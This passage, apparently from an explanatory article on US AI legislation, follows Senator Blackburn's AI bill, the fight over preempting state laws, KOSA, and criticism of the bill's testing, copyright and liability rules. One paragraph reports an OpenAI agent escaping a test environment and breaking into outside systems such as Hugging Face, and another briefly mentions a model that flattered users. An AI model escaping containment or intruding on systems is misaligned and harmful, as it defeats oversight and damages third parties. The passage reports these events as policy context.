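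Cochrane told Mitchell that his institute would oppose a bill that preempted "far more than what you protect". By that test, a federal rule on chatbots for minors could replace state rules on the same subject, but not a state law on AI in hiring. Other advocates withheld their endorsements until they could read the text. Reports that Meta had dropped its opposition to the package alarmed one advocate who had worked on KOSA. Blackburn had kept much of these groups' trust, but their praise in April did not commit them to supporting what she negotiated in June.

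By late June the talks were in trouble. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that White House officials disagreed over how much state law to override. The House was also moving a version of KOSA without the duty of care, which Blackburn had called a red line. She said she was grateful that the White House had signaled support for that duty.

On 20 July Trump invited Blackburn and Cruz to the Oval Office to discuss her package, but she left without his endorsement (Duball, 2026, *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*). Duball relays conflicting reports about Cruz, whose committee would have to approve the package. Politico described him as wary of its chances in the Senate, while Punchbowl News later reported that he would back it. The meeting shows that Blackburn had access to the president, but four months after she released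 the draft he had still not publicly committed to it.

KOSA did better apart from Blackburn's AI bill. ParentsSOS wrote to Cruz and Cantwell in July asking their committee to take up KOSA unchanged, with its duty of care and its protections for state law intact. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that a Senate committee later advanced the Senate version in a group of four child-safety measures. This was progress for a cause Blackburn had led for years, but it owed less to her AI bill's strategy of getting KOSA through Congress by attaching it to preemption. Cochrane had suggested in April that KOSA and the GUARD Act might pass both chambers if Congress separated them from the rest.

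### The rival drafts

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released their own draft in early June. It would preempt state AI laws for three years, formally establish the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and require certain developers to address risks before releasing models. Blackburn's draft would also authorize the center, but none of the accounts cited here credits her with the House proposal. A safety group complained that the House draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

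Her talks with the White House may have delayed the House draft. Axios took them as a sign that the Obernolte-Trahan proposal was unlikely to be the bill used to set AI policy in that Congress. But in July the proposal's sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on federal oversight of the most advanced models.

The debate also shifted that month, after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside systems, including those of the AI software platform Hugging Face. Members of Congress responded with bills on testing models before release and keeping the ability to shut them down. Blackburn's package, which focused on children and artists, did little to address testing or shutdown.

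In September Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models, aimed at preventing catastrophes. Their draft would also let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, and would override state AI laws. Citing a Reuters report, Stan (2026) writes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Thune, Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were running the talks, and does not credit Blackburn with any of this work.

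Her draft had also combined a duty of care and federal testing with some preemption, but the resemblance is fairly loose. Her draft's duty covers foreseeable harm to a chatbot's users, such as the person with an eating disorder. The September version was about disasters that could affect people who had never used the product, and Cruz spoke of biological and nuclear threats. The AI safety groups had wanted Congress to take up these risks, and when it did, Blackburn was not among the senators leading the work.

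The September talks had not produced a law by the election either. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress was still struggling to reach consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation. At the end of September, the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms concerned AI's electricity costs, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026). After the Democrats won in November, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thought that a federal standard might still come, but without ending the patchwork of state laws. Blackburn will leave the Senate about two weeks after the new Congress convenes.

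## What do supporters of preemption hold against her?

People who want federal law to override state AI laws have criticized Blackburn far more for the bill she proposed than for helping to defeat the moratorium. In July 2025 a few of them complained that she had gone back on a deal. Complaints multiplied after December, mostly about how much federal regulation she wanted to replace state laws with. Accusations that she fought preemption and then proposed it herself are surprisingly hard to find in their writing.

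### The broken deal

Blackburn did go back on an agreement. Reason, a libertarian magazine, wrote that she "reneged", and Senate records make that hard to dispute. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2602 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) shows that a Tennessee Republican submitted the compromise text on 29 June. That was almost certainly Blackburn, since nothing suggests that the state's other senator, Bill Hagerty, took part in the talks. Two days later she said there were "problems with the language" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, Associated Press), although the language was apparently her own.

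As the Institute for Law & AI had warned, her exemptions would probably have failed, which is a better reason to withdraw than a loss of nerve. Supporters of preemption could more fairly complain that she agreed too soon. She had been discussing exemptions with Cruz for several days, and the problematic wording was already in the text when she endorsed it. It is unclear whether she asked Cruz to delete that wording before she withdrew.

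Cruz mostly blamed people other than Blackburn. He said the deal could have "passed easily" if she had kept to it, but he held "outside interests" on the left or abroad responsible for its failure. According to Brown and O'Brien, he listed China, Governor Gavin Newsom of California, a teachers' union leader and "transgender groups", among others. They noted that he left out the many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had opposed the moratorium. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Arkansas governor and Trump's former press secretary, had led a letter from a majority of Republican governors, and she credited Blackburn with "leading the charge". Outside pressure did help move Blackburn, but much of it came from her usual allies and Trump's supporters.

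"Easily" is also doubtful, because several other Republicans still opposed any moratorium, and even with Blackburn's vote the margin would have been a vote or two. The compromise did have support. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick praised the new wording on the day she withdrew, according to CFO Dive, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called it "a much-needed measure". But Cruz formally proposed the compromise on 1 July and it was withdrawn the same day, according to Bill Sponsor. If he had had the votes without her, he would presumably have used them. So he was probably right that the deal depended on Blackburn, but he probably overstated the majority it would have had.

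The technology industry was disappointed but did not single her out. A week before the vote, Gary Shapiro, who heads the Consumer Technology Association, had argued that the moratorium would help startups and give Congress time to act (Shapiro (2025)). Afterwards his colleague Michael Petricone told Axios that the "failure" left startups with a chaotic patchwork of state laws. Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group backed by Meta, said China would benefit. Neither Petricone's nor Kelly's quoted statement mentions Blackburn. A year later, *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI, Deepfakes, and Children's Safety* (2026), a statement from the technology policy think tank ITIF, still called the removal a mistake but attributed it to Congress. Perhaps it made little sense to blame one senator for a 99–1 vote, especially a senator whose help the industry might need to pass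 a federal law.

### Did she change her mind about preemption?

None of the preemption supporters cited here says outright that Blackburn fought preemption in 2025 and then proposed it. The closest thing to a charge of inconsistency comes from Techdirt, a technology policy blog that dislikes her whole bill, including its preemption. Its article *Marsha Blackburn Bundles Every Bad Tech Bill Into One* recalls a video she made fourteen years earlier, after federal regulators adopted net neutrality rules requiring internet providers to treat online traffic equally. In it she said there had "never been a time when a consumer needed a federal bureaucrat to intervene". *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is Every Bit As Bad* (Brown, 2025), published in Reason, likewise noted that Blackburn had once favored light-touch regulation of the internet.

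This criticism is fair, since a bill that lets the Federal Trade Commission set safeguards for chatbots is very different from the position in the video. But it concerns how much the federal government should regulate, not whether states may regulate too.

Blackburn's public statements on preemption were fairly consistent. On 18 June 2025, before the deal, she called for a national standard and said that the states were "standing in the gap" in the meantime, according to the Nashville Scene. When she withdrew from the deal and broke with Cruz on 30 June, she objected to preemption without federal protections. She said states should remain free to act "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and a privacy framework, the Washington Examiner reported.

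A week later, Blackburn (2025) made the same argument at greater length in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children*, and added the NO FAKES Act to the list of laws that Congress should pass first. In her view, states should respond quickly to a new problem and see how their approaches work, and then Congress should, "if necessary", pick the best of them for a national standard. Her examples included Tennessee's ELVIS Act and a North Dakota law against using AI-powered robots and drones to stalk people.

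By January 2026, Blackburn was arguing for her own bill, a position her statements from the previous summer had already pointed to. In *Why America Needs One Rulebook for AI* (Blackburn, 2026), she contrasted the bill with a "blanket AI moratorium" that would remove state protections and put no federal laws in their place. She wrote that her bill would "preempt state protections with strong federal guardrails".

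The compromise with Cruz is much less consistent with Blackburn's position that Congress should pass certain laws first. For about a day, she accepted a five-year pause although Congress had passed none of them. The exemptions were meant to cover children and artists, but a state law written specifically for AI in hiring would have gone unenforced, with no federal replacement. The two-year pause she had proposed to Cruz would have spared existing AI laws, but it too would have held back many new ones before Congress had acted. She seems to have been willing to give up some state powers as long as the laws she cared about survived.

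Her bill also went beyond the examples she had given in 2025, which concerned children, likeness and privacy. According to the December summary, as quoted by Techdirt, the bill would override state laws on how developers of the most advanced models manage "catastrophic risk". It arguably met her condition by offering a federal testing program in that area, but she had not named catastrophic risk as a subject on which states should eventually give way.

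### The case against her bill

Supporters of preemption had long waited for a Republican bill with the slogan "one rulebook," but many of them hated Blackburn's. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a free-market advocacy group, for example, strongly supports a single national standard, but its *TPA Urges National AI Standard Without Red Tape* (2026) called her version heavy-handed and at odds with Trump's policy. Two weeks later, its *Profile in Cowardice* (2026) accused her of an "excessively timid and fearful view of technology" while invoking the president's name.

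Others made the same complaint about the name. Brown thought Blackburn had chosen the title to win Trump's endorsement and, with it, the support of Republican lawmakers. Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, called the bill the "name, image, and likeness" version of the White House framework, according to Mitchell. The joke refers to the likeness rights that Blackburn has championed, and suggests that she used Trump's brand without adopting his policy. Leamer, Neil Chilson, the anti-tax campaigner Grover Norquist and others had signed a letter that praised Trump's direction on AI and asked Congress to match it (Independent Women (2026)).

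Blackburn replied to Leamer that Trump had asked her to write the bill. When the White House published its own framework, she welcomed it "to this important discussion" and said she wanted to codify the president's agenda. McGarry (2026), in *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance*, argued that if she wanted that, she should abandon the bill, because it was Trumpian in name only.

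The Center for Data Innovation objected to the whole design of the draft. In *Blackburn's Discussion Draft Is Not a Serious Starting Point*, Omaar called it a "mood board" for old grievances with Big Tech and preferred the bipartisan proposals already under discussion in both chambers. The criticism is partly fair, since the draft combines many older bills, some of which have little to do with AI. But packaging popular bills with preemption was also a way to build a majority for it. A bill with only preemption would have pleased the think tanks, but the Senate had just shown little support for preemption on its own. One endorser, the Alliance for a Better Future, made roughly this point in a statement published by Senator Blackburn's office, calling the bill the most complete proposal yet to command "the broad coalition a national standard requires".

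#### Testing the most advanced models

The most detailed criticism came from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank on the right. Its paper *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) focused on testing, copyright and liability.

The draft's testing rules were stricter than Blackburn's summary suggested. A company would have to join the Energy Department's program before releasing an advanced model. If the department asked, the company would have to hand over its source code, training data and the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company that refused could not deploy the model, and The New American's *Trump, Blackburn Push to Federalize AI Control* reports penalties of up to $1 million a day for noncompliance.

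The Foundation for American Innovation thought a second federal testing program would be wasteful and dangerous. The government already had a Center for AI Standards and Innovation that tested models by agreement with companies. The draft would write that center into law while giving the Energy Department 90 days to build another program with no new money. That would give foreign spies another place to look for the weights of leading models, which represent billions of dollars of investment and fit on a thumb drive. The foundation counted 159 successful intrusions at the department between 2010 and 2014, and noted that in July 2025 foreign hackers breached a plant that makes parts for nuclear weapons.

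The security argument is strong against collecting weights but weak against testing, because officials could test a model on the company's own computers. The foundation also wanted testing to stay voluntary, which it called "a healthy equilibrium". But by September, Cruz and other Senate negotiators were considering letting the government block models it judged unsafe, which made Blackburn's compulsory testing look less extreme than it had in April.

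Thierer's sharpest objection, quoted by McGarry, was that the draft "even flirts with the idea of nationalization of AI labs". The Foundation for American Innovation says the provision instructs the Energy Department to study nationalization. A study might lead a future administration to consider the idea, but it would not take over any company, so the text hardly supports a stronger word than "flirts".

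#### Copyright

The critics' strongest objection concerned copyright, where the draft plainly contradicted the White House. The draft would declare that AI training is not fair use and change the test for whether a model's output infringes. Today, a songwriter who sues over a song written by a model generally has to show that it is substantially similar to an existing song. Under the draft, it would be enough that the output "derives from" copyrighted works, a phrase the draft does not define. The Foundation for American Innovation argued that everything a language model writes derives from its training data in some sense, so the rule would make virtually every major model illegal. A court might read the phrase more narrowly, since copyright law already has a concept of derivative works, but a company could hardly base its plans on that.

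The libertarian Cato Institute doubted that the rule would help the independent creators Blackburn had in mind. It argued that they often don't register their work and can't afford to sue, so the big studios would gain most. Nashville's songwriters evidently disagreed, since their association endorsed the bill.

#### Lawsuits and political bias

Thierer also warned of "an unprecedented wave of lawsuits". The Cato Institute suggested such lawsuits might discourage companies from releasing a model and correcting it after complaints, as OpenAI did with one that flattered its users too much. Cato thought a duty of care would force developers to delay releases repeatedly to avoid such mistakes. That overstates the draft, which asks for "reasonable care" against "reasonably foreseeable" harms. A company would have a good defense if nobody could have predicted the flaw, but it might still have to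 prove that in court, and Techdirt argued that only a few giant companies could afford to do so repeatedly.

Even the Foundation for American Innovation liked one of the liability provisions, which would make foreign developers name an agent in the United States to receive legal papers. An American who wants to sue a Chinese developer with no US office currently must go through a slow international procedure.

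Brown feared that the audits for political bias would let political appointees decide what counted as bias, and that developers would tilt their systems toward whichever party was in power. In *Trump's AI plan clears the field — then occupies it*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute warned conservatives that a future progressive administration would inherit the same powers. Blackburn's case for the audits was partly personal. In her January article, she wrote that AI models had fabricated criminal allegations against conservatives, including her. The complaint is serious, but an audit for political bias is an odd remedy because a false accusation would harm a Democrat just as much.

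#### What did Trump want?

Much of this criticism assumes that Trump wanted light regulation and that Blackburn was quietly adding something else. *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Gets AI Policy Wrong*, from the Consumer Choice Center, another free-market group, said her proposal contradicted his vision on every point. The White House framework did ask for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. But McGarry, who admired the framework, complained that its tools for parents resembled KOSA. The Competitive Enterprise Institute went further, describing a single "Trump/Blackburn" design full of duties, liabilities and reporting burdens.

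By June the White House was negotiating over KOSA and the NO FAKES Act, and ITIF was warning that tying such bills to preemption could "sabotage" the debate on each. The critics were right that Trump's framework did not support Blackburn's copyright rule, but the White House had moved much closer to her on children's safety and digital replicas than they wanted.

### The opposite complaint

Some conservatives objected to the bill's preemption itself. The New American, the magazine of the John Birch Society, a right-wing group long hostile to federal power, attacked Trump and Blackburn for centralizing control of AI. It noted that the bill's full title refers to state regulation as "chaos", and argued that a single federal framework would sideline the rules that states such as California and New York had begun writing. It also objected that the age checks could leave companies with a record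 linking people's identity documents to what they did online.

The magazine was probably right about state laws on catastrophic risk, but less so about the rest. In *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, a note to clients, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg reported that many state laws on bias audits, transparency and accountability for algorithms might survive under the draft's general savings clause, which preserves other state law. The firm advised companies not to assume they could end their state compliance programs. That may have been the most discouraging part of the bill for businesses that had hoped for a single set of rules.
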